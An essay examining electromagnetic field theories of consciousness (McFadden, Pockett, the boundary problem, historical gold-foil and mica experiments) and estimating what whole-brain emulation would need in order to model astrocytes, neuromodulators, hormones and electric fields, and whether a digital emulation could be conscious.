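McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, now describes the brain as a hybrid computer, in which neurons do the unconscious processing and interference between waves in the brain's electromagnetic field does the conscious processing. He thinks this explains why people can do only one demanding task at a time, because new information always interferes with what is already in the field. But weak fields add together without changing one another, so any competition between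 two thoughts would still have to take place in the neurons.

Nor can the field contain information that its sources lack. At the brain's frequencies, the currents and charges in the tissue fix the field almost instantly. Let N be the complete state of these sources, F the field and S whatever the person is looking at. Then

I(F; S) ≤ I(N; S)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Griffiths and colleagues use for causal specificity. Nothing calculated from N alone can reveal more about S than N does. McFadden largely accepts this, and said in 2002 that a complete description of neurons' firing would specify the field. His claim is that the field holds the same information in a unified form. Measuring the amount of information in each can't test that.

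Another difficulty is that fields weaken with distance. McFadden estimated that one neuron's field could affect other cells within about 75 micrometres, or roughly 200 neighbours in the same plane. The fields of synchronised groups reach further, but the field of a small group of parallel neurons falls with the cube of distance, so at 10 centimetres it has a millionth of its strength at 1 millimetre. The brain areas that handle sound and colour are centimetres apart, so their fields barely overlap.

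The problem is clearest in split-brain patients. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Some of these patients behave as if each half had its own awareness, although the halves still lie side by side in the same field. McFadden replies that distant parts of the field share information only through relays of synchronised neurons, which the surgery cuts. This reasonably explains the patients' behaviour, but it implies that axons and synapses unite the two halves, which contradicts his main argument that they can't.

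### Pockett's layered fields

Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, identifies experiences with particular spatial patterns in the electromagnetic field. On this theory, the right pattern would be conscious even if a machine produced it instead of neurons. Her book *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000) explained how the conscious field might act back on the brain, but in 2002 she objected that the patterns fade within a few millimetres, so most of them can't reach the neurons that control movement.

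Pockett responded by giving up the idea that consciousness directly causes behaviour. She cites Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s, in which brain activity leading to a movement began about 350 milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. In later experiments, misleading people about when they had moved changed their estimate of when they had decided to move. Pockett concludes that people don't experience the start of an action and only infer afterwards that they must have willed it.

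Pockett then used this conclusion to work out which fields are conscious. The cortex generally has six layers of cells, but the motor areas appear to lack layer 4. If starting a movement is unconscious, she reasoned, a conscious field may need the shape that layer 4 gives it. According to *Archive for December, 2012* (2012) on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, this shape has a negative region at the top, then a positive, a neutral and another positive region. Pockett derived seven predictions from the hypothesis and said existing evidence supported four of them.

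The anatomy is less clear than she assumed. In 2014 Yamawaki and colleagues reported that the motor cortex of mice does have a layer 4, with much the same connections as layer 4 in other areas. If the same is true of people, the motor areas offer no simple contrast between conscious and unconscious fields.

Pockett also had doubts about the evidence. *Difficulties with the Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, a 2007 update, acknowledged that researchers had found field patterns that vary with experience in rabbits and cats but not in people. In Walter Freeman's work on rabbits, each smell had its own pattern of wave strength across the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smell. The pattern changed when the rabbit learned to associate the smell with something new. Pockett suspected that the equivalent human patterns don't reach the scalp, and called for recordings from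 the surface of the brain.

McFadden objects that a field with no effects would be a "ghost in the machine". If the field never influenced neurons, a person's experience of red would play no part in making them say "I see red". Their words would match the field only because the same neurons produce both. An experiment that relies on what people report would then give the same result if the neurons, rather than the field, were conscious.

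### The boundary problem

In physics, the electromagnetic field is a single field that extends throughout the universe. A theory in which this field unifies experience therefore has to explain why one person's experience doesn't merge with everyone else's, which philosophers call the boundary problem. McFadden answers that only fields strong enough to influence neurons contribute to consciousness, but a field weakens gradually and has no natural edge.

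Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler proposed a different answer in their general resonance theory of 2019. They are panpsychists: they think all matter has at least a trace of consciousness. In their theory, small conscious units combine when they resonate, or oscillate at a shared frequency, because information then flows between them faster. The resulting mind extends as far as the resonance does.

Hunt later suggested a size limit, the distance that a signal travels in one cycle:

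x = v / f

where v is the signal's speed and f the shared frequency. For signals that travel along axons at 5 metres per second and a rhythm of 40 cycles per second, x is 12.5 centimetres, which is close to the size of a brain. But *The goo that binds us* (2026), a recent paper on field resonance, puts the speed of field waves in the brain at 47 to 57 kilometres per second. At 50 kilometres per second, x is 1.25 kilometres, which would take in a good many other brains. The theory could add that the field is too weak to matter at that distance, but then it again depends on a gradual fading.

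In 2023 Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy looked for the boundary of a mind in the electromagnetic field's topology, meaning the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as a doughnut's hole. A pocket of the field that closed on itself would have an exact boundary, which might separate one mind from the rest of the field.

This would solve the problem of gradual fading, but nobody has shown that such pockets exist in a brain or correspond to minds. At the brain's frequencies, the electric field is almost exactly the slope of a voltage, so its lines can't form closed loops, just as a path that always runs downhill can't return to its start. Magnetic field lines can form loops, but the brain's magnetic field is extremely weak. Other topological boundaries, such as surfaces between field lines that end in different places, occur in any complicated field. Proponents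 would have to specify which of them enclose a mind, and why a similar boundary in a radio doesn't.

### Why only some fields would be conscious

The same blog's *Archive for January, 2005* raises the question of why the Earth's magnetic field and television broadcasts wouldn't be conscious too. McFadden's answer, in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* (2002), is that a broadcast can communicate only what someone has put into it, while a conscious field has to encode complex ideas and influence what its owner does.

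This criterion would also partly explain why most of the brain's own field is unconscious. McFadden estimates that the field carries about 10¹² bits per second, while conscious thought handles about 40. A neuron's voltage ranges over about 130 millivolts, and the field can affect only neurons within about 1 millivolt of firing, so fewer than one in a hundred should respond at any time. A hundredth of 10¹² is 10¹⁰ bits per second, so this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

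The criterion also fits badly with the claim that the field itself is conscious. If two brains had identical fields, but the neurons in one were slightly further from firing, so that the field didn't affect them, McFadden would have to count only the other brain's field as conscious. Consciousness would then depend partly on the neurons. Someone who thinks that neurons are conscious could apply the same criterion to neural activity, counting as conscious whatever activity influences a person's reports. That is close to global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

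McFadden's position on other objects is unclear. In 2002 he wrote that all information has some awareness, even in a single electron, and reserved the word "consciousness" for fields that can communicate. In their 2023 review, *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, Jones and Hunt take this to imply a form of panpsychism. In 2020 McFadden denied that his theory implies panpsychism for objects such as toasters. His two statements are compatible if a toaster's field can be aware without being conscious, but the theory would still imply that toasters have experience.

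### Scanners and magnets

People do memory tests inside brain scanners with magnetic fields of 3 teslas, about 60,000 times as strong as the Earth's. This is an apparent problem for the theory that experience is a field, because a strong outside field might then be expected to disrupt it.

McFadden replies that a steady magnetic field only bends the paths of moving charges, so it should have little effect on neurons. External electric fields barely enter the head because its fluids conduct electricity. He cites a calculation that a power-line field of 1,000 volts per metre produces only 40 microvolts per metre inside the head, about 100,000 times weaker than the hippocampus's theta field. Phone signals oscillate too fast to interact with brain rhythms.

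This explains why neurons do not respond to a scanner. It also means that scanners are not a problem for cemi, which counts only the part of the field that affects neurons. A theory that identifies experience with the field's pattern alone needs a further rule to exclude the scanner's effect, because the scanner greatly changes the magnetic field in the brain whether or not any neuron responds. Pockett's version has one, since it applies only to patterns of local field potentials.

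McFadden also points to transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil on the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses. These can interrupt speech, suppress vision and change reaction times. In 2002 he argued that the pulses induce electric fields about as strong as the brain's own, and concluded that the brain's fields must also affect its computations. But the fields he cites, 20 to 150 volts per metre, are at least five times as strong as the theta field, and they can make neurons fire. Any theory in which experience depends on neurons therefore predicts that such pulses will disturb experience.

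Weak currents through the scalp are a better test because their fields are within the natural range. People mainly notice tingling skin and sometimes flickers of light, which probably come from the retina. A defender of field theories could plausibly reply that such a smooth field has no pattern and so adds no content to experience, but the theories then predict very little until someone can apply a field with a detailed pattern.

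### Gold foil and mica plates

Researchers tested a field theory much more directly in the 1950s. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, had proposed that seeing a shape produces electric currents in the visual cortex, in a pattern that resembles the shape. If so, distorting the currents should distort what an animal sees.

In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tried to short-circuit these currents in monkeys by laying strips of gold foil on the visual cortex or pushing gold pins into it. The monkeys could still tell apart the visual patterns they had learned.

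In 1955 Roger Sperry and his colleagues trained cats on a harder task, distinguishing a triangle from very similar shapes, so that even a modest distortion should have caused errors. They then put tantalum wires into the visual cortex of some cats and insulating mica plates into that of others. The cats kept most of their ability to tell the shapes apart.

The metal was probably a poorer short circuit than it seems. Metal in salty fluid exchanges current with the fluid mainly by storing charge at its surface, so it blocks steady currents and resists slow ones. A square centimetre of smooth gold stores roughly 20 microfarads, which at 10 cycles per second gives an opposition to current of

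1 / (2π × 10 × 20 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 800 ohms

A millimetre of brain tissue with the same area has a resistance of only about 33 ohms. Much of the current would therefore have flowed around a pin instead of through it, though a long strip of foil could still have carried some.

Mica blocks currents of any frequency, so the plates were a better test of Köhler's theory, which needed currents to spread sideways through the cortex. The cats' performance is good evidence against his theory but much weaker evidence against the newer ones, because most of the current behind local field potentials runs at right angles to the surface of the cortex, along the dendrites of pyramidal cells. A plate pushed in from the surface lies parallel to that current and hardly blocks it. Pockett accepts that these experiments disproved Köhler's theory but says the fields in her theory are different.

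The experiments also measured only behaviour. They could have detected a large, lasting distortion that made the animals choose the wrong shape, but Pockett's theory predicts only changes in experience that leave the animals' choices intact, and the experiments could not have detected those.

### Influence and identity

The evidence that fields influence neurons has improved much since 2002. McFadden's 2013 paper cites a study in which Fujisawa and colleagues applied a field of 40 cycles per second to slices of rat hippocampus, matching the strength and shape of a rhythm the tissue can produce itself. With the field on, a neuron injected with current first spiked after about 160 milliseconds instead of 38. McFadden also cites the experiments by Fröhlich and McCormick on ferret cortex and by Anastassiou and colleagues on rat cortex.

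He regards these results as showing that neurons both generate the field and are influenced by it. Christof Koch, whose laboratory ran the rat cortex experiments, was more cautious, saying in Caltech's *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire* that what such effects mean for the brain's computations was still speculative.

An experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s suggests that evolution could use electromagnetic fields. Adrian Thompson had a computer randomly vary the wiring of a chip and keep the versions that were better at telling two tones apart. After about 5,000 generations, the chip could distinguish the tones well using only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of these cells had no wired connection to the rest, yet the chip failed without them. They probably acted through electromagnetic coupling.

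None of this shows that a field is conscious. Glutamate influences neurons far more strongly than the field does, and evolution has made use of it, but nobody concludes that experience consists of glutamate. McFadden's 2025 paper also cites Pinotsis and Miller's work on working memory as a serious challenge to theories based on neurons. Even if their disputed analysis is right, it shows only that the field carries a memory and helps to control the neurons.

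McFadden's first 2002 paper contains a prediction that bears on whether consciousness is identical to the brain's electromagnetic field. Different firing patterns can produce the same field, so if the cemi theory is correct, a person could not tell such patterns apart by experience. An experimenter might stimulate two different sets of neurons in a patient with implanted electrodes, adjust the currents until the fields matched, and ask whether the sensations differed. A difference would count against the theory.

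The difficulty is how closely the fields have to match. Different sources can produce the same field at a distance, but not at every point inside the tissue. If the voltage V is known everywhere, the net current flowing out of the cells at each point is

−σ∇²V

where σ is the tissue's conductivity and ∇²V measures how sharply the voltage curves in space. If the conscious field includes detail at the scale of single membranes, two firing patterns with different membrane currents can never produce the same field, and the experiment is impossible. If only the field averaged over a millimetre or so is conscious, the experiment is possible in principle, and cemi would fail if patients could feel a difference that the averaged field did not contain.

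## What it takes to add these factors to a simulation

A computer can calculate the brain's electromagnetic field whether or not the field is conscious. Researchers also have equations for astrocyte calcium, dopamine diffusion and blood cortisol. Adding any of these to a spiking network takes extra variables, and measurements that brain scans mostly don't provide.

The spiking network itself is cheap to run for a small brain. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. In a human brain, synapses would take up most of the memory. With 86 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron and 4 bytes per synapse, the synaptic strengths alone need

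86 × 10⁹ × 5,000 × 4 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1,700 terabytes. The voltage and input variables of all the neurons add less than 1 terabyte. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the speed of links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing power does.

The other factors would add roughly the following:

| Factor | Added variables | Time step | Data required |
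|---|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes | Calcium, IP3 and channel state, per cell or per branch | About 10 ms | Which astrocyte touches which synapse, and what it releases |
| Neuromodulators | Concentration in each small cube of tissue, and occupied receptors on each neuron | 0.5 to 50 ms | Release sites, uptake rates and each neuron's receptors |
| Hormones | Blood level, and gene activity in each neuron | Seconds to minutes | Receptors, the genes they control and the person's daily rhythm |
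| Electric fields | Voltage in each small cube, and at least two compartments per neuron | 0.1 to 1 ms | Each neuron's shape and position, and the tissue's conductivity |

### Astrocytes

Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation*, added astrocytes to NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks. Each astrocyte has three variables: its calcium concentration c, its level p of the messenger IP3, and the fraction h of its IP3 channels that are able to open. Leaving out noise, the main equations are

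dc/dt = J_channel(c, p, h) − J_pump(c) + J_leak(c)

dp/dt = (p₀ − p) / τ + Δ·S

Calcium leaves the internal store through the IP3 channels (J_channel) and a slow leak, and a pump returns it. S is the train of incoming spikes, each of which raises IP3 by Δ. The resting level of IP3 is p₀. When calcium passes a threshold, the astrocyte sends a slow current to nearby neurons.

To measure how much computing time the astrocytes added, the team replaced them with stand-ins that sent a constant current. In networks with equal numbers of neurons and astrocytes, the working astrocytes increased the time spent updating cells by 81% to 112%. The simulator advanced every cell in steps of at most 0.2 milliseconds. Calcium events last for seconds, so updating the astrocytes in much longer steps would probably be accurate enough and would add little computing time.

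These figures show what it takes to simulate a plausible model of an astrocyte, but that model may not be the right one. The simulated astrocytes release glutamate, the most disputed gliotransmitter, and each has a single calcium level for the whole cell. Guttenplan and colleagues' fly experiments also suggest that calcium alone can't capture how an astrocyte's sensitivity changes.

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that emulating glia in the same way as neurons would require at least ten times as much storage. They didn't derive the figure, but textbooks of the time often gave a ratio of ten glia per neuron. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells in the human brain, so adding glia only about doubles the number of cells.

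The number of cells matters less than how much detail each one needs. Three 4-byte variables for each of 85 billion cells take about 1 terabyte, which is negligible next to the memory the synapses need. If astrocytes act on each synapse separately, the same three variables at every synapse take about 5,200 terabytes and raise the total from 1,700 to 6,900 terabytes. This is a fourfold increase, so a tenfold increase looks too high even then, unless each contact needs many more variables.

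### Diffusing chemicals

For each neuromodulator, the model divides the tissue into small cubes and tracks the concentration C in each:

∂C/∂t = D\*∇²C − Vmax·C / (Km + C) + release

The first term spreads the chemical and the second removes it by uptake, as in Ejdrup and colleagues' dopamine model. The share B of a neuron's receptors that the chemical occupies then follows

dB/dt = k₁·C·(1 − B) − k₂·B

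where k₁ and k₂ set how fast molecules bind and leave. B then changes the neuron's threshold, time constant or synaptic strengths.

The size of the cubes largely determines the cost. With the simplest numerical method, the calculation becomes unstable if the time step exceeds Δx²/6D\*, where Δx is the width of a cube. For dopamine, with D\* at 322 square micrometres per second, the longest step is about 52 milliseconds for 10-micrometre cubes and 0.5 milliseconds for 1-micrometre cubes. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 trillion of the larger cubes, so one chemical needs

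1.4 × 10¹² / 0.052 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹³ updates per second

This is about a third of the 86 trillion updates per second for the neurons. But there are about 200 known modulators, and if all of them diffused like dopamine, they would need about 60 times as many updates as the neurons. Using cubes 1 micrometre wide would multiply the number of updates by another 100,000, because there would be 1,000 times as many cubes and 100 times as many steps.

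Even 10-micrometre cubes are too coarse for the dorsal striatum, where the average dopamine molecule travels only about 8 micrometres before uptake. A modeller could use fine cubes only around release sites, or model dopamine signalling as a slow synapse if dopamine acts mainly at contacts between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest first calculating each chemical's range to find out which ones need spatial detail.

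### Hormones

A hormone needs one variable for its level in the blood and perhaps a few more for other organs. Its slow effects on genes need a variable G in each neuron:

dG/dt = (B − G) / τ

Here B is the share of receptors that the hormone occupies, and τ is several hours. Updating one such variable in each of 86 billion neurons once a minute takes 1.4 billion updates per second, which is trivial, but measuring these effects would be much harder.

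### Electric fields

The voltage V in the fluid follows from the volume-conductor equation

−∇·(σ∇V) = i

where σ is the conductivity and i is the net current leaving the cells per unit of volume. The slope of V gives the field E, which shifts each neuron's voltage by roughly λE.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the storage by dividing the brain into 10-micrometre cubes, a tenth of the distance over which voltages fade in the cortex. Each cube has two vectors with three components each, plus six numbers for conductivity in different directions. At one byte per number, the total is

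1.4 × 10¹² × 12 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ bytes

or 17 terabytes, which they round to the order of 10. One byte is too coarse for solving the equation accurately. But the field is just the slope of V, so a single voltage can replace both vectors. With 4 bytes per number, each cube then needs 28 bytes and the brain 39 terabytes, about 2% of what the synaptic strengths need.

Processing is harder, because the voltage in each cube depends on currents everywhere else. If solving for the voltages takes 100 operations per cube and has to be done every millisecond, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The largest supercomputers can perform that many, but they would also have to exchange data between processors at every step.

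This calculation would add nothing to a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, because these neurons are points, so current enters and leaves at the same place and produces no field. Each neuron needs at least two compartments, such as a cell body and a dendrite, to produce a field or respond to one. Cubes of 10 micrometres are also too large to resolve the narrow spaces where ephaptic effects are strongest, such as those around Purkinje cell axons.

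### What scanning misses

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the wiring cost about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome. Mapping a human brain at that price would still cost $8.6 trillion. The map would also lack most of the chemistry, because electron microscopy shows cell shapes and synapses clearly but reveals little about receptors, ion channels or neuropeptides.

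Expansion microscopy can show more of these molecules. It swells the tissue so that a light microscope can pick out labelled proteins at individual synapses. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a program on such images and electrical measurements from the same tissue, so that it can predict a neuron's constants from images alone. The training data don't exist yet. Kording and colleagues also acknowledge that a protein's presence doesn't show how well it works, that some chemical states may not survive death, and that nobody knows how much of diffusion or astrocyte signalling the images would reveal.

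Preparing the tissue also distorts the space through which chemicals and currents travel. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, compared mouse cortex after standard chemical preservation and after rapid freezing:

| | Frozen | Chemically fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume outside cells | 15.4% | 2.5% |
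| Share of volume in astrocytes | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Spine synapses with an astrocyte alongside | 34% | 62% |
| Gap from synapse edge to nearest other membrane | 166 nm | 53 nm |

Chemical fixation also shrank the cortex by about 30%, so a given piece of tissue lost roughly nine-tenths of the fluid between its cells. If a modeller used the scan without correcting for this shrinkage, dopamine released in the simulation would reach about nine times its real concentration. The simulated tissue would conduct electricity about a sixth as well as real tissue, which would make the voltages outside neurons six times too large. The list of synapses that an astrocyte touches would also be unreliable.

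Frozen tissue better matches diffusion measurements in living tissue, which put the space between cells at about 20%, according to *Current Techniques for Investigating the Brain Extracellular Space*. But in brain slices that Korogod and colleagues froze, ice had damaged everything deeper than about 10 micrometres, so freezing is poorly suited to whole brains. In *Extracellular space preservation aids the connectomic analysis of neural circuits*, Pallotto, Watkins and colleagues (2015) used a more practical method that preserved the space during chemical fixation. Software then made fewer errors in tracing neurons.

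### How far the wiring gets

Models without any of these factors have done surprisingly well on short reflexes. Shiu and colleagues' fly model scored 84% or 91%, depending on the tests counted. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to salt, would inhibit feeding. When the team activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended their feeding tubes less often to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

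In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walks to food, stops to groom and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team chose by hand how neural activity controls the body, and that the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The fly's realistic movements are therefore little evidence that a brain can function without them.

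In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu and colleagues' constants and trained nothing, so there was no trained controller between brain and body. They included 6,281 glial cells in the network but modelled them as ordinary neurons. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. A rewired version, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, reached 18%.

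This is weaker evidence for the wiring than it seems, because a hand-written rule turns the fly according to which side smells stronger. The network supplies only a signal for how attractive the odour is, which comes from the mushroom body, the fly's centre for smell memory. In another arena, simulated flies without the mushroom body reached none of three sources. When the team held the signal constant, the flies reached all three, and the rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. The task therefore passes a clamp test, because it requires a steady attraction to odours but not the mushroom body's changing activity.

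Mammal-sized models have had much less testing against behaviour. In 2025, researchers simulated a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a simplified spiking model of one human cortical hemisphere. Both models mainly show that computers can run networks of this size.

### The same model with and without one factor

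Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour against criteria they had written down beforehand, and seven passed. The team then added missing features one at a time. The results are the most direct evidence so far of what such features do in a whole-brain model.

The first addition was a gap junction. In real flies, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump through both chemical synapses and gap junctions. The connectome contains only the 13 chemical synapses, and the model's jump neuron stayed silent. It fired when the team added a connection as strong as 104 synapses on each side, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike.

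The second was background activity. In the silent network, activating a steering neuron increased the drive to the legs on its own side, the opposite of what happens in real flies. When every neuron received weak random input, activating the steering neuron reduced that drive, as in real flies, though the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold. But the same background activity almost abolished the response to sugar, which the silent model had reproduced. Adding a real feature can therefore make part of a model worse, because the model's other constants suit a network without that feature.

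The third was a dopamine-like signal that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body during learning. All 20 simulated flies reached an odour source before training, and none did after the team paired the odour with the signal. But flies that received the signal alone also avoided the odour, so the avoidance didn't depend on the pairing. About two-thirds of the mushroom body's odour-sensing cells fired constantly, so the signal weakened their synapses whether or not the odour was present. After the team cut the strength of one class of synapse elsewhere in the smell pathway to 15%, only pairing the signal with the odour produced avoidance. A test of whether neuromodulation matters can therefore give the wrong answer if the rest of the network is wrong.

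In this experiment the signal came from outside the network. It did not diffuse, and the model's own dopamine neurons did not produce it.

### How fitting hides a missing factor

Minnick and colleagues kept their constants fixed because fitting makes it impossible to tell how much of the result comes from the wiring alone. The worm model in Morrison and Young's *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) takes the opposite approach. The activity xᵢ of each of its 15 core neurons follows

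τ dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ)

where f describes the neuron by itself, W the gap junctions and A the synapses, and σ sets negative activity to zero. The wiring diagram shows which synapses exist, but Morrison and Young estimated their strengths and signs from 22 whole-brain recordings.

The equation has no term for neuropeptides, but the fitted synaptic strengths can include their effects. Suppose the real strength of one neuron's influence on another is 2 + 3M, where M is the level of a neuropeptide. If M is 1 throughout the recordings, the fitted strength is 5 and the model fits perfectly. If M then falls to 0.2, the real strength falls to 2.6, but the model still uses 5. The core neurons also receive the recorded activity of 112 other neurons, which already reflects any effects neuropeptides had on those neurons in the living worm.

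Matching a model's average firing rate can also hide the effect of astrocytes. In their comparison, Jiang and colleagues adjusted the constant current from the astrocyte stand-ins so that the neurons would fire at about the normal rate. The neurons fired 4.64 spikes per second, compared with 4.76 with working astrocytes. Anyone who judged the model by this average would conclude that astrocyte calcium makes no difference. But in another version of the model, strengthening the neurons' input to astrocytes switched the network from sparse firing to bursts that spread across it. A constant current could not reproduce this change.

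More recordings of the same kind won't solve the problem, and neither will training the network to perform a task. Kording and colleagues point out that the constants may need refitting when the task changes.

### Tests that could expose it

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose testing both an emulation's network and its behaviour. Network tests would compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and responses to stimuli. Behavioural tests would cover memory, attention, language, movement and personal memories. The aim is to match the original rather than to score well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

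They warn that a model may fail outside the range of conditions it was built for, and that even a comprehensive set of tests can't guarantee fidelity. Most of the tests they list assume a healthy person in an ordinary state, where a fitted model is most likely to succeed. To expose a missing factor, researchers would have to repeat the tests under conditions that change it, without using those results to fit the model. Kording and colleagues likewise want models to predict the effects of drugs and stimulation that were absent from the data used to fit them, and they want the scoring agreed in advance.

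Linssen and Koene also suggest comparing a model with alternative versions of itself. For an omitted factor, this could work as follows:

1. Build one version with the factor and one without it.
2. Fit both to the same recordings, with the same number of adjustable constants.
3. Shorten the time step until the results stop changing. Too long a step can make neurons fire together artificially, which could look like an effect of astrocytes or fields.
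4. Predict how the brain responds to a drug that acts on the factor, then compare both predictions with the real response.

The second step matters because a version with more constants may fit better even if the added factor does nothing. The factor also needs to vary naturally in the recordings. In the neuropeptide example, recordings with M always at 1 can't separate the 2 from the 3, so even the version that includes the neuropeptide could predict the drug's effect wrongly.

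## Factors merely omitted and factors no digital emulation could capture

An emulation could include every one of these factors, respond to every drug as the original brain does, and still lack consciousness if consciousness depends on the physical factors themselves. Arguments against digital emulation often mix up three claims about what a computer leaves out:

- A factor is merely omitted if a computer could calculate its effects but the model doesn't.
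- A factor is physically absent if the computer calculates its effects but doesn't contain the thing itself.
- A factor is uncomputable if no program can calculate its effects, even approximately.

If an emulation leaves out a chemical, a modeller can add equations for its effects, but no number of equations will make the emulation contain the chemical itself. An uncomputable factor would be the worst case, because the emulation would behave wrongly as well as lacking the physical factor.

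| Factor | Merely omitted from a spiking network? | When would its physical absence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Glia | Yes | If consciousness requires living cells |
| Neuromodulators | Yes | If it requires real chemical signals |
| Hormones | Yes | If it requires a living body |
| Ephaptic effects on spikes | Yes | Only if the field that causes them matters in itself |
| The electromagnetic field itself | Its effects are | If a field theory of consciousness is correct |
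| Metabolism | Its effects on firing are | If consciousness requires real self-maintenance |

There is no good evidence that any of them is uncomputable.

### The case for uncomputable factors

A digital computer applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

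In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that brains may do things that computers can't do exactly. He mentions continuous electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of events and freely diffusing transmitters. Computers also can't exactly reproduce random and chaotic processes.

These cases differ from Turing's because a computer can approximate them. Suppose dopamine decays with a time constant of 35 milliseconds, so that 36.79% of it is left after 35 milliseconds. A simple program using steps of 1 millisecond gets 36.26%, and one using steps of 0.1 milliseconds gets 36.74%. Making the steps ten times smaller makes the error about ten times smaller, so the error can be reduced far below the brain's own noise. A program can also draw random numbers with the right distribution. A chaotic emulation would drift away from the original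 brain, as would a perfect biological copy.

Roger Penrose uses Gödel's theorem to make a more radical case for uncomputability. Roughly, he argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules could prove, so their thinking can't be computation. The usual reply is that the theorem applies only to consistent rules, and mathematicians can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Even if Penrose were right, his argument would give no reason to think that this ability comes from glia, hormones or fields.

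Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, saw little evidence that what neurons do is uncomputable, and later experiments on astrocytes, neuromodulators and fields have not provided any. A more realistic worry is that an emulation that had to track every molecule might be computable in theory but impossible to run. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation.

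### A field that exists only as numbers

An emulation that includes ephaptic coupling can reproduce the electric field's effect on spikes. If a theta field of 4 millivolts per millimetre moves a neuron's spike by 2 milliseconds, the emulated spike can move by the same amount.

A computer emulating a brain's electric field does not contain that field. It stores a field value such as 4 as a row of bits, each a tiny charge or voltage in a memory chip. Reversing the field in a brain reverses the force on every charge in the tissue, whereas changing 4 to −4 in the usual number format flips a single bit. The values for two neighbouring patches of tissue may be on chips metres apart, and two computers of different designs can run the same emulation while producing completely different fields.

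If conscious experience is the brain's field, as McFadden believes, the emulation would reproduce what the person does without having the person's experience. He concludes that today's computers aren't conscious, because engineers carefully stop the parts of a chip from interfering with each other through their fields, so the fields play no part in the computation. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* extends his argument about neurons to a computer that predicts the weather, in which no single physical thing holds all the information behind the output "rain".

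McFadden proposes a hybrid computer in which a field would do some of the work:

1. Ordinary digital circuits process information and also produce synchronised electrical signals.
2. These signals generate an electromagnetic field. Antennas, resonators and waveguides shape it so that its waves reinforce or cancel each other.
3. Field-sensitive transistors detect the result and change how the digital circuits behave.

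McFadden also suggests evolving such circuits by trial and error, as Adrian Thompson did with his tone-detecting chip. He calls the design very sketchy. It would need shielding from outside signals, nobody knows how it would learn, and he leaves open how anyone could check that it was conscious.

It is also unclear why a waveguide's field would be conscious, even if the brain's is. An air-filled waveguide 1 centimetre wide carries only waves with frequencies above about 15 billion cycles per second, hundreds of millions of times higher than those of the brain rhythms that McFadden links to awareness. His theory leaves open which properties of the brain's field a machine would have to copy.

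Attaching electrodes to a digital emulation could produce an electric field closer to the brain's. About 1.4 million electrodes, spaced a millimetre apart in a brain-sized block of conducting gel, could roughly reproduce the calculated voltages. Sensors would measure the field in the gel and pass the measurements to the emulated neurons. Such a system would be extremely difficult to build, but it shows that field theories rule out conscious emulation by digital hardware alone without ruling it out for all machines.

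### Why behaviour would not reveal the difference

Suppose the emulation has a switch. In one position, its neurons respond to the field in the gel. In the other, the gel is turned off and they respond to the calculated field. If the measured and calculated values agree to within the brain's noise, the switch makes no consistent difference to the spikes, so the emulation says "I see red" in both positions and, if asked, says that nothing has changed. But if the field in the gel is conscious, the switch turns that consciousness on and off.

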